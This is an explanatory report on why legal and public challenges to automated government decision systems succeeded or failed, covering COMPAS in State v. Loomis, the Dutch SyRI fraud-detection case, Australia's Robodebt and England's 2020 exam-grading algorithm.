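# What made challenges to automated government decisions succeed or fail

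## What counts as an automated government decision, and what counts as overturning one?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, using rules or a model fixed in advance. Governments use such software to calculate debts and award grades. They also use decision-support tools, whose output an official should weigh before deciding. Some of these tools estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People have challenged both kinds of software, in court and outside it, with very uneven results.

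Four challenges show the range of cases. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis argued that a judge should not have consulted a computer-generated score before sending him to prison, and in 2016 he lost. In the Netherlands, civil-society groups sued over a fraud-detection system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), and in 2020 a court struck down the legislation behind it. Australia's government conceded in 2019 that it had unlawfully raised a debt under the welfare scheme known as Robodebt. In England, an algorithm that set exam grades in the summer of 2020 was dropped four days after the first results came out.

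Contestability is the practical ability of affected people, or those acting for them, to challenge a decision or a system and have it changed. Specialists have not settled on a definition. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that contributors disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it should protect individuals. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), a study of American public defenders, draws on earlier research to separate challenges to a single output, to a decision that relies on it, and to the system as a whole. The aim of an individual challenge is to correct one person's decision, while the aim of a system-level challenge is to stop or change the system for everyone.

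### Arithmetic, statistics and data-matching

Robodebt used a fixed calculation called income averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. It then compared those figures with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. A person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen with no pay, so the person appears to have claimed too much. Anyone with the payslips can find the mistake using simple arithmetic.

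The Wisconsin and English systems were statistical models, which estimate something about one person from records of other people. The Wisconsin tool, COMPAS, is a commercial product that generates risk scores, which are numbers or grades estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend, from data on similar people. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS reports show three scores as bars on a scale of one to ten, for risk before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

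The government cancelled England's summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exams regulator Ofqual. Schools then submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject, with a rank order, and exam boards adjusted the grades using a statistical model. *Process for awarding GCSEs, AS and A levels summer 2020*, an explainer on Alec Reed Academy's website, lists the factors in the adjustment: past national results in the subject, the earlier attainment of the school's current pupils compared with previous years, and the school's own recent results. If a school's grades looked too high compared with these data, the boards lowered them. A pupil's own work affected the grade only through the teachers' judgement of it.

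Errors in a statistical model are harder to demonstrate than errors in arithmetic, because the output can be wrong for the person even when every fact on file is right. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that COMPAS would give a medium or high score for violence to an offender who was young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision, even if that person had never committed a violent offence.

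SyRI combined data-matching with weighted indicators. Public bodies pooled records from up to 17 categories, including tax, debts, housing, education and health insurance. Software then checked the records for indicators, facts that make fraud more plausible. One of the few examples the government published was a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year. Rarer indicators carried more points, and a total below a preset cut-off produced no hit. This is the Dutch State's own account, as reported in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The judges could not verify it because the State refused to disclose the model.

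The categories overlap somewhat. Robodebt also began by matching two agencies' files, but it used no points or threshold, and it produced a bill, whereas SyRI produced names for investigators.

### Software that decides and software that advises

Whether a system makes a decision or only advises an official can affect people's legal rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. That right may not apply if an official makes the final decision.

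Robodebt and the exam model decided outcomes. Under Robodebt, the averaged income figure became the basis of the debt unless the benefit recipient supplied better information. In England, Ofqual told schools that the vast majority of students would receive calculated grades (*Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results*, July 2020).

COMPAS was officially a decision-support tool. The Wisconsin corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012 to help its own staff plan supervision and treatment. The report that gave the sentencing judge Loomis's scores warned that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The judge still named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation.

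SyRI is hard to classify. Its software flagged people, government analysts reviewed the flags, and the agencies that received the resulting risk reports could not impose a sanction based on a report alone. The claimants argued that a risk report was itself an automated decision, but The Hague District Court did not decide the point. It did find that a report significantly affected a person's private life, because the ministry could keep it on a register for two years, police and prosecutors could ask for it, and the person might never learn of it.

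An official's presence is, by itself, weak evidence that a decision wasn't automated. A more useful test is meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the information, authority and time to change the outcome. An agency can call its software advisory without giving officials any of these.

### The routes open to a challenger

A challenge usually starts with an internal appeal, in which the agency reviews its own decision. Merits review may follow, in which a tribunal or another official makes a fresh decision on the facts. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how these steps fit together in Australian law and points out that reviewing decisions one at a time may never expose a system-wide fault. Exposing a fault may not be enough to stop it, either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic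 injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Robodebt scheme continued even after numerous rulings at the first tier of the country's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging.

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. The court can examine whether the body had legal authority, which is the power in legislation that it needs before it may act. A court that finds a decision unlawful normally sends the matter back instead of making a new decision. But if the flaw is in the method, every other decision made with that method has the same flaw. Lawyers therefore look for a test case, one person's case chosen because its outcome will settle many others. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) announced the end of such a case, brought for Robodebt recipient Deanna Amato.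 The case ended with consent orders, which are court orders whose terms both sides agree, made without a contested judgment. In England, a claimant must normally send a pre-action letter, which formally sets out the claim, before starting judicial review, and a public body sometimes concedes at that stage.

In constitutional and human-rights review, a court tests a decision, or the legislation behind it, against a higher law. Loomis, in an ordinary criminal appeal, invoked due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes liberty or property. The Dutch groups relied on the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under that right, the court applies a proportionality test, asking whether the aim justifies the interference and whether there are enough safeguards.

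A class action joins many people's claims in one proceeding, can recover money for all of them, and shifts the expense of suing away from individual claimants. Lyons and colleagues note that cost, time and ignorance of their rights keep many people away from court. Six applicants brought the Robodebt class action on behalf of about 648,000 people. Their law firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to cover any costs order against them. An independent referee put the reasonable legal costs at A$8.4 million, and the judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case if the firm had not taken on the financial risk.

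Other routes avoid the courts. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can look for faults across thousands of files but usually makes recommendations rather than orders. A parliamentary inquiry can question ministers and officials and put their answers on the record. Australian governments can also appoint a royal commission, a formal public inquiry led by a commissioner. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began work in August 2022, almost three years after the scheme had stopped, so it could establish what had happened but could not stop the scheme. A public campaign has no formal powers, and its influence depends on how much ministers fear it. Heavy public criticism of Robodebt had built up by the end of 2016, according to the royal commission, but the government persisted for nearly three more years.

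### A scale of success

"Winning" covers several different outcomes, which fall roughly into this order:

1. Correction: a court, tribunal or official puts one person's decision right.
2. Restriction: the system stays, but officials may use it only within new limits.
3. Stopping: the government ceases to use the system.
4. Restoration: people get back the money or status they lost.
5. Non-return: the practice does not come back under another name or statute.

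A challenge that fails at one level can still succeed at the next. Loomis did not get his sentence corrected, but his appeal led to restrictions on the use of COMPAS scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required every report that contains them to include written warnings about the tool's limits. The SyRI claimants got the system stopped but little else they had asked for. The court refused to make the State disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

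In the exam case, stopping and restoration happened together. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated grade. Restoration took longer in Robodebt. The government promised refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million in the class action, which the court approved in June 2021. Those terms changed on 23 June 2026, when the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside the first four paragraphs of the 2021 orders.

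### The four cases at a glance

| | Loomis | SyRI | Robodebt | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States (Wisconsin) | Netherlands | Australia | England |
| Decision at stake | A prison sentence, with a risk score before the judge | Whom to investigate for benefit, tax or labour-law fraud | Whether a benefit recipient owed a debt | GCSE, AS and A-level grades |
| Number affected | One defendant in the case; tool in statewide use | Residents of areas in five projects; no headcount in the judgment | About 433,000 people | Most candidates that summer |
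| Who challenged | Loomis, through his lawyer | Civil-society groups, two writers and a trade union federation | Benefit recipients, legal aid lawyers and a class-action firm | Pupils, families and campaigning lawyers |
| Route | Due process claim in a criminal appeal | Human-rights review in a civil court | Merits review, a test case and a class action | Public protest and threatened judicial review |
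| Launch to end | 2012; still in use after the 2016 ruling | January 2014 to February 2020 | July 2015 to November 2019 | Four days from the first results, August 2020 |
| Result | Sentence upheld, use restricted | Legislation struck down | Government conceded, then refunded | Model withdrawn, higher grade awarded |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as the start or end of a system. SyRI gained its statutory basis in January 2014, but Dutch agencies had used it or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using it in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, traces Robodebt to a pilot in early 2015, some months before the period covered by the class action.

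How much a challenger stood to lose does not explain the results. Loomis had the most to lose of any individual in the table, and he was sentenced to six years' confinement followed by five years' supervision. The Robodebt demands averaged a little over A$4,000 each, though they did terrible harm to some of the people who received them. In the SyRI case, four civil-society groups won, but the court ruled the claims of two private individuals and a national council of welfare clients inadmissible. COMPAS may have had little or no effect on Loomis's prison term, since the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score. The courts' different treatment of secrecy is harder to explain. The Dutch judges never saw SyRI's risk model and held its lack of transparency against the State. The developer of COMPAS also kept its method secret from Loomis and the courts, but his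 sentence was upheld.

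## Why did Eric Loomis lose his challenge to a secret risk score?

Eric Loomis lost mainly because the judge who sentenced him said afterwards that the COMPAS score had made no difference, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. All seven justices voted to uphold the sentence on 13 July 2016, although they did not know how COMPAS calculated a score and did not find that it was accurate. They upheld it because Loomis had to show both that something was wrong with the score and that the judge had relied on it, and he had not done so.

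### The plea, the score and the sentence

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven it only after the shooting, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

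The corrections department then wrote a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, and attached a COMPAS assessment. The assessment rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scores. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group. As Freeman explains in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016), a 1 puts a person in the lowest tenth of the group, a 2 in the next tenth, and so on, with 8 to 10 counting as high. An 8 therefore means that the person ranked above at least 70% of the group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. If most of the group is low-risk, someone who isn't especially dangerous can still get a high score.

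At the sentencing hearing in August 2013, the prosecutor cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne went through Loomis's criminal record, work history and treatment needs, and told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed two years in prison and two under supervision for fleeing, and added four years in prison and three under supervision for taking the car. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

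Horne also did not believe Loomis's account of the shooting and treated his part in it as an aggravating factor, which may well have lengthened the sentence more than the score did.

### What the defence expert said

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In January 2015 his lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist with extensive training in COMPAS. According to *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015), Thompson testified that COMPAS was built to help corrections departments allocate resources, much as an insurer uses accident tables to set premiums and reserves. An insurer can charge all teenage boys more without knowing which of them will crash. Thompson thought a judge who used COMPAS to decide whether to send someone to prison ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating the danger that person posed. He said that even if 95% of defendants who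 go to trial are found guilty, a court can't convict the next one without a trial.

He also told Horne that the court could not tell how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The State called no witnesses, but it got some useful answers from Thompson. *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), the State's reply, records his agreement that everything COMPAS measures is relevant to sentencing and that judges may use the assessment to identify treatment needs. The State also said he was wrong about what goes into it. Thompson had testified that the risk bars depend on age at first offence, current age and criminal history. According to the developer's guide, the general score also reflects drug involvement and criminal associates, and the violence score reflects problems with work and education.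 So the only expert in the case and the State's lawyers disagreed about which facts the software used, quite apart from how it weighed them.

### Could Loomis check the score?

Due process entitles a Wisconsin defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, and that includes a chance to check the presentence report. Rosenberg relied on two precedents. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the trial judge had used parts of a report that the lawyers had not seen. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), Wisconsin's court of appeals applied the same principle to lesser sentences. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could see his scores but not how they were calculated. Rosenberg compared this to showing a defendant a report's recommended sentence while hiding the findings behind it.

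The Supreme Court of Wisconsin called the comparison "imperfect" (paragraph 53). Loomis's report listed 21 questions with the recorded answers, such as the number of times he had been arrested (12) and returned to custody while on parole (five or more). The court held that he could have checked these answers (paragraph 55). It added that the judge had seen the same copy as Loomis, and that Loomis was free to argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong (paragraph 56).

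This can correct wrong facts but not wrong weights. If the software gives too much weight to an early arrest, the score can be misleading even when every answer on the form is correct. The list may also have been incomplete, since the full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. In May 2017, Wall, Blanco and colleagues, lawyers for the federal government, noted in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* that the record did not show whether the report contained every fact behind the scores, though Loomis had not complained of this.

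The justices read several studies of COMPAS but said in a footnote that they could not judge their reliability. A 2012 New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second Californian study, in 2010, found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study.

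Schimel and Remington argued for the State that researchers can test such a tool without its formula, by following people with each score and counting how many reoffend. On the usual measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they put COMPAS at 0.66 to 0.73. The court cited the same handbook but gave the range as 0.50 to 0.73. Such a study can test the tool as a whole, but a defendant awaiting sentence can't run one, and the results wouldn't tell him whether the software had scored him correctly.

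### A score about groups

Rosenberg's second argument was that COMPAS scores people by the group they resemble, while Wisconsin law requires a sentence fitted to the individual. Northpointe states in its guide that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. The court agreed, at paragraph 68, that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. But it saw no violation where the score was one factor among several, and it reasoned at paragraph 72 that more information helps a judge fit a sentence to the individual.

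The court also expected judges to overrule the score when it didn't fit the defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Judges do depart from it, though not always in the defendant's favour. In *State v. Samsa* (2015), the defence wanted the judge to follow a low score, but the judge refused and the court of appeals upheld the sentence.

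### Gender, and the claims Loomis did not bring

The court had held in *State v. Harris* (2010) that due process forbids a sentence based on gender. Both sides agreed that COMPAS took gender into account but disagreed about how. Rosenberg believed that being male raised the score directly. The State said the software only ranked men against men and women against women. If the State was right, gender may have helped Loomis, because men reoffend more often than women, so a man can rank lower among men than in a mixed group. Northpointe's published comparison groups separate men from women, which fits the State's account but doesn't rule out Rosenberg's.

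The court left this dispute unresolved. It concluded at paragraph 86 that using gender made the scores more accurate, which benefited defendants as well as the justice system. It also held that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender when choosing the sentence.

Rosenberg had cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had defended the law with statistics on drink-driving by young men. But the Court decided *Craig* under equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that limits how far a state may treat groups differently. The Wisconsin court noted at paragraph 80 that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so it did not have to decide whether that guarantee allows a state to rely on accurate statistics about men and women at sentencing.

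In a brief filed in December 2015, Rosenberg stated that possible racial discrimination was not before the court. In May 2016, seven weeks after the oral argument, the news organisation ProPublica published its analysis of racial differences in COMPAS's errors. The justices cited the analysis, but they had no claim about race to decide.

### "Exactly the same" sentence

Loomis's best remaining hope was to show that the score had influenced Horne, but at the January 2015 hearing Horne said it had not. He said he had used it only to corroborate what the other factors showed, and that without it "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he gave the score "little or no weight", and then quoted his statement at paragraph 106.

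According to paragraph 103, Rosenberg said at oral argument that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. This damaging answer conceded that the other factors could lawfully support six years in prison, but not that Horne would have chosen six years without the score.

But there was evidence that Horne had relied on COMPAS. He had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. When the court of appeals sent the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, it described him as having relied on COMPAS. Even Schimel and Remington, writing for the State, said that he "did rely on COMPAS at sentencing" and defended his doing so.

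Rosenberg also had a recent precedent from the same court. In *State v. Travis* (2013), the trial judge had wrongly believed that the offence carried a mandatory minimum penalty, and later ruled that the mistake had not affected the sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin discounted that ruling and looked at the sentencing transcript instead, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin Supreme Court sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013). The majority in *Loomis* cited *Travis* for general principles but did not discuss this part.

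The most likely explanation is that the judge in *Travis* had made a plain mistake about the law, while nobody had shown that Loomis's score was false. Another Wisconsin appeal, *State v. Michael J. Wegge*, published by Justia, sets out the steps courts follow for such claims. The defendant must first prove that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it. If the defendant succeeds, the State must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the sentence.

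Loomis had to prove an error by clear and convincing evidence, but he had no access to the formula that might have shown one. Because he didn't prove an error, the State never had to prove that it was harmless. Yet the court held that no violation had occurred partly because it found that the sentence would have been the same without the score. In an ordinary harmless-error case, the State would have had to prove that. Here the court relied largely on the sentencing judge's own statement, supported by the fact that he had discussed other factors at sentencing.

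Stricter rules of evidence might have helped Loomis. At a Wisconsin trial, a judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before admitting the opinion. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS would probably fail this test because the defence could not examine how it produced its scores. The court did not consider the argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The State could therefore use the score without calling anyone to explain it. Rosenberg contrasted this with Wisconsin's commitment proceedings for sexually violent people, where the State had called experts to testify about actuarial tools and the defence had cross-examined them.

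Anyone who challenges a decision-support tool faces the same difficulty, because officials can call a score corroboration when they agree with it and ignore it when they don't. COMPAS made the difficulty worse because it drew largely on criminal history, which Horne had also read for himself and which could justify the same sentence without the score. Horne may have been right that the score made no difference, but he was not well placed to know. *State v. Loomis*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the ruling, describes the risk of anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards evidence once one has seen it, however weak it is. A judge who sees an unexpectedly high score may lengthen a sentence without realising that the score is the reason.

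### The limits and the five cautions

The appeal did produce new rules for later cases. Paragraph 98 sets out the ban on using risk scores to decide on prison or the severity of a sentence, and adds that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Under paragraph 99, judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits and give five cautions, set out at paragraph 100:

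- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
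- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A higher court could overturn a sentence that broke these limits, but they are easy to satisfy. Paragraph 88 allows judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to assess whether community supervision would be safe. Both uses help determine who goes to prison, which paragraph 98 prohibits. Horne had ruled out probation partly because of the risk tools, and the court still found that he had stayed within the limits. A judge who mentions a high score and then discusses the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime has probably done enough to comply.

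The cautions only inform judges, and the warning in Loomis's own presentence report had not stopped Horne from citing the score. In July 2014, at the first hearing on Loomis's request for a new sentence, Horne said that judges regularly received training in using COMPAS to choose between prison and community supervision. That training could weaken the effect of a printed warning.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicts that the cautions will have little effect. Judges learn that studies have "raised questions" but not how serious the problems are, so they cannot tell how far to discount a score. The system they work in also encourages them to use these tools. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on general research about how people treat numerical advice, not on data about Wisconsin judges.

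### What the concurring justices added

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that judges may consider a score by weighing it with other factors, but that relying on it, in the sense of depending on it, would violate due process. Her distinction makes the rule clearer but not much easier to enforce, since one can seldom tell from a transcript how much a judge depended on something. In this case, the State said Horne had relied on the score, while Roggensack thought he had mentioned it in passing.

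Justice Shirley Abrahamson was more concerned about how little the court understood. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, on the tool's history and accuracy. The court refused without explanation. Abrahamson, who dissented from the refusal, wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get". The court then cited Northpointe's publications in its opinion.

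Abrahamson would have required any judge who considers a score to discuss on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. This would give an appeal court more to review than a printed caution does. It would also require judges to assess a formula they cannot see.

### Was the ruling right?

Freeman argues that the court misapplied its precedents and gave defendants warnings instead of protection. She calls for a moratorium on COMPAS at sentencing. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests excluding tools whose methods are secret, or restricting them until there are more studies. It also notes that the court asked judges to correct for bias in a tool meant to correct their own biases.

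The best defence of the ruling is that judges without a score still have to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and they often do it by intuition, which nobody can inspect either. Schimel and Remington made a similar point about psychiatrists. The US Supreme Court has allowed psychiatrists' opinions on future dangerousness at sentencing, even though a defendant cannot know how much weight they gave each fact. Wall and colleagues pointed to federal courts, where a probation officer may give the judge a confidential recommendation on the sentence. Appeal courts have accepted this as long as the defendant can see the facts behind the recommendation, and Loomis had seen his answers.

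These comparisons are only partly fair, because a defence lawyer can cross-examine a psychiatrist and a judge has to give reasons. Wall and colleagues accepted that a secret method might contain flaws that a defendant could not effectively counter with other evidence. They noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by developing tools with published factors and weights. They also thought that a secret score might breach due process if it helped to set a presumptive prison term, or if the defendant could not see the facts that went into it. Their defence of the Wisconsin ruling works only if the score had very little influence on the sentence, and the main evidence for that was Horne's statement.

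### The US Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in October 2016. Wisconsin waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response anyway and then, in March 2017, invited the federal government to give its views (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin* docket). These requests were a sign of real interest in the case. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General* (2017) reports an estimate that the Court orders a response in perhaps 2 to 3% of cases, and describes the request to the government as even more unusual.

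Wall and colleagues advised the Court to refuse Loomis's petition. They said that risk scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention in a later case, but that so far only one other state's highest court, Indiana's, had considered a similar question. Loomis mentioned race in his petition but had left it out of his Wisconsin appeal, and no court had established how COMPAS used gender. They also said that any constitutional error was "likely harmless", because Horne had said he would have imposed the same sentence. Horne's statement thus counted against Loomis a second time. The government's lawyers had not seen the presentence report or the COMPAS assessment, which Wisconsin law keeps sealed, so they relied on the state court's description of both.

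The U.S. Supreme Court denied Loomis's petition on 26 June 2017 without giving reasons (*Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The denial left the Wisconsin ruling in force but did not mean that the Court agreed with it. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, treated the Wisconsin ruling as an endorsement. It announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a notice subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", that Wisconsin could keep using the tool to help judges.

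## How was the Dutch SyRI system struck down when no one outside had seen its risk model?

The claimants in the SyRI case won because they did not have to prove the risk model wrong. Both sides agreed that linking people's records interfered with their private lives, so the Dutch State had to justify doing it. The State could not do so convincingly while it kept the model secret, even from the three judges. On 5 February 2020, without deciding whether SyRI had ever flagged the wrong person, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation lacked the safeguards required by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life.

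### From a request to a risk report

SyRI ran as a series of separate projects. A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply the system. Their request had to include the project's aim, the data each body would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. A steering group advised the minister, who announced the start of each project in the Government Gazette.

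The bodies sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept the key in a separate file. Software then scored the coded records against the risk model. If the total passed the cut-off, the foundation used the key to identify the person again and sent that person's data to the ministry. The foundation then had four weeks to destroy its own files.

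Analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate checked these cases for errors and chose the ones worth investigating. The minister sent the alliance a risk report on each and entered it on the two-year register. The bodies had to report back on what they found, and the analysts could use the results to adjust the model.

The law did not require anyone to tell people that the register held a report on them. They could ask whether it did, but they first had to suspect it. Residents in one Rotterdam project received an information letter, though the law did not require that either.

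The government published a few examples of indicators besides the sudden rise in a bank balance. One was owning several lock-up garages and registering multiple vehicles in a short time, which might point to hidden assets. Another was two people claiming benefits from separate addresses while living together. The risk model, the algorithm that compared it with the records, and the method the analysts used afterwards all stayed secret, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). In 2017 the government refused to give Parliament this information, fearing that it would become public and help fraudsters avoid detection.

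Dutch agencies launched five SyRI projects after legislation authorised the system, including two in Rotterdam, one in neighbouring Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. At the hearing, the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. According to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*, the software flagged 1,263 addresses in Rotterdam as suspicious.

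Between 2008 and 2014, agencies completed 21 projects with SyRI or its precursors, 19 of which concentrated on particular neighbourhoods. An earlier project, Waterproof, began in 2005 and used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The Dutch data protection authority criticised it, and investigators moved the record-linking into a closed environment that they called the "black box".

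Parliament passed the SyRI act in October 2013 without debate. In 2014 the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation, objected that the proposed rules hardly limited the data agencies could use. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the government largely ignored these objections.

### Who was allowed to sue

Dutch law lets an organisation sue on behalf of other people if its articles of association give it that role and it actually promotes their interests. Without this rule, SyRI might never have been challenged in court, because hardly anyone could know that the system had processed their data.

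The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Civil Rights Protection Platform and Privacy First met the test easily because they defend human rights or privacy in general. The State objected to a fourth claimant, an umbrella organisation for independent psychotherapists and psychiatrists, partly because SyRI could not process medical data. The court admitted it anyway because other records, such as those on a person's obligations to return to work, might concern its members' patients (paragraph 6.13).

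The court found the claim of the National Client Participation Council, which speaks for benefit recipients in consultations with the government, inadmissible. The State had not contested the council's admissibility, but the court has to check this on its own initiative. It found at paragraph 6.14 that the council was a consultative body without legal personality, and that no statute gave it the capacity to sue.

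The two individual claimants were the novelist Tommy Wieringa and the philosopher and columnist Maxim Februari. As individuals they needed a concrete personal interest, but they offered no facts to suggest that SyRI had processed their data. The court held at paragraph 6.15 that it was not enough that the legislation could in theory apply to almost anyone in the country. A resident of one of the project areas would probably have had a stronger claim, since the Gazette had announced the projects.

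The trade union federation FNV joined the case in September 2018 to support the claimants and made no claims of its own.

These rulings on standing also determined whom the judgment protected. The court declared that the SyRI provisions were not binding on the four admitted organisations and the people whose interests they represent. Those people include all Dutch citizens, whom Privacy First represents.

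### The campaign around the case

The claimants planned a public campaign from the start, called *Bij Voorbaat Verdacht* ("Suspected in Advance"). Privacy First announced that NJCM's litigation project had set up the case and that Wieringa and Februari would be the campaign's ambassadors. The campaign's supporters appeared on popular television talk shows.

The campaign against SyRI was at first mostly about privacy. An article on OpenGlobalRights, by the director of a New York University project on digital welfare, credits the trade union FNV with drawing attention to the increasingly harsh treatment of people on benefits. In the summer of 2019 FNV campaigned against SyRI in two poorer neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, and press coverage surged. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a June 2019 newspaper report that SyRI had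 not uncovered a single case of fraud.

In October 2019 Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court an amicus brief, a rare step for a UN official in a Dutch case. According to his office's later press release, published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), he had concluded that SyRI discriminated against the poorest people in the Netherlands. The brief was more cautious in at least one passage, which was sensible because Alston had not seen the model either. That passage, quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), says SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights".

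Alston's brief also compared SyRI with Dutch systems for detecting tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes. Those systems met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Dutch SyRI Case* credits him with showing that the case also concerned the right to social security and the stigma of living on benefits.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the brief probably influenced the outcome. The director of the New York project agrees, but he helped prepare it. The judges mentioned Alston's support when they described the claimants' argument about stigma, yet they decided the case on privacy grounds that the claimants had raised in 2018. The campaign's effect is easier to see in Rotterdam, which gave up SyRI in 2019 without a court order.

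### The aim and the need were accepted

The claimants relied on a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Dutch constitution forbids judges to rule on whether acts of Parliament are constitutional. Judges can, however, set aside legislation that conflicts with binding treaty provisions. Article 8 of the Convention allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves one of the listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society.

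The State won the early parts of this argument. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the court agreed that the government should use new technology to do it. The claimants denied that there was a "pressing social need" for SyRI, saying that the projects had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would deal with the problem at its source.

The court rejected both points. The State had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, and the claimants did not contest these figures. The figures measured how much fraud there was, not how much SyRI had found. But the court held that European case law did not require the State to prove in advance that the system would work (paragraph 6.77), so SyRI's poor record played no part in the ruling against it.

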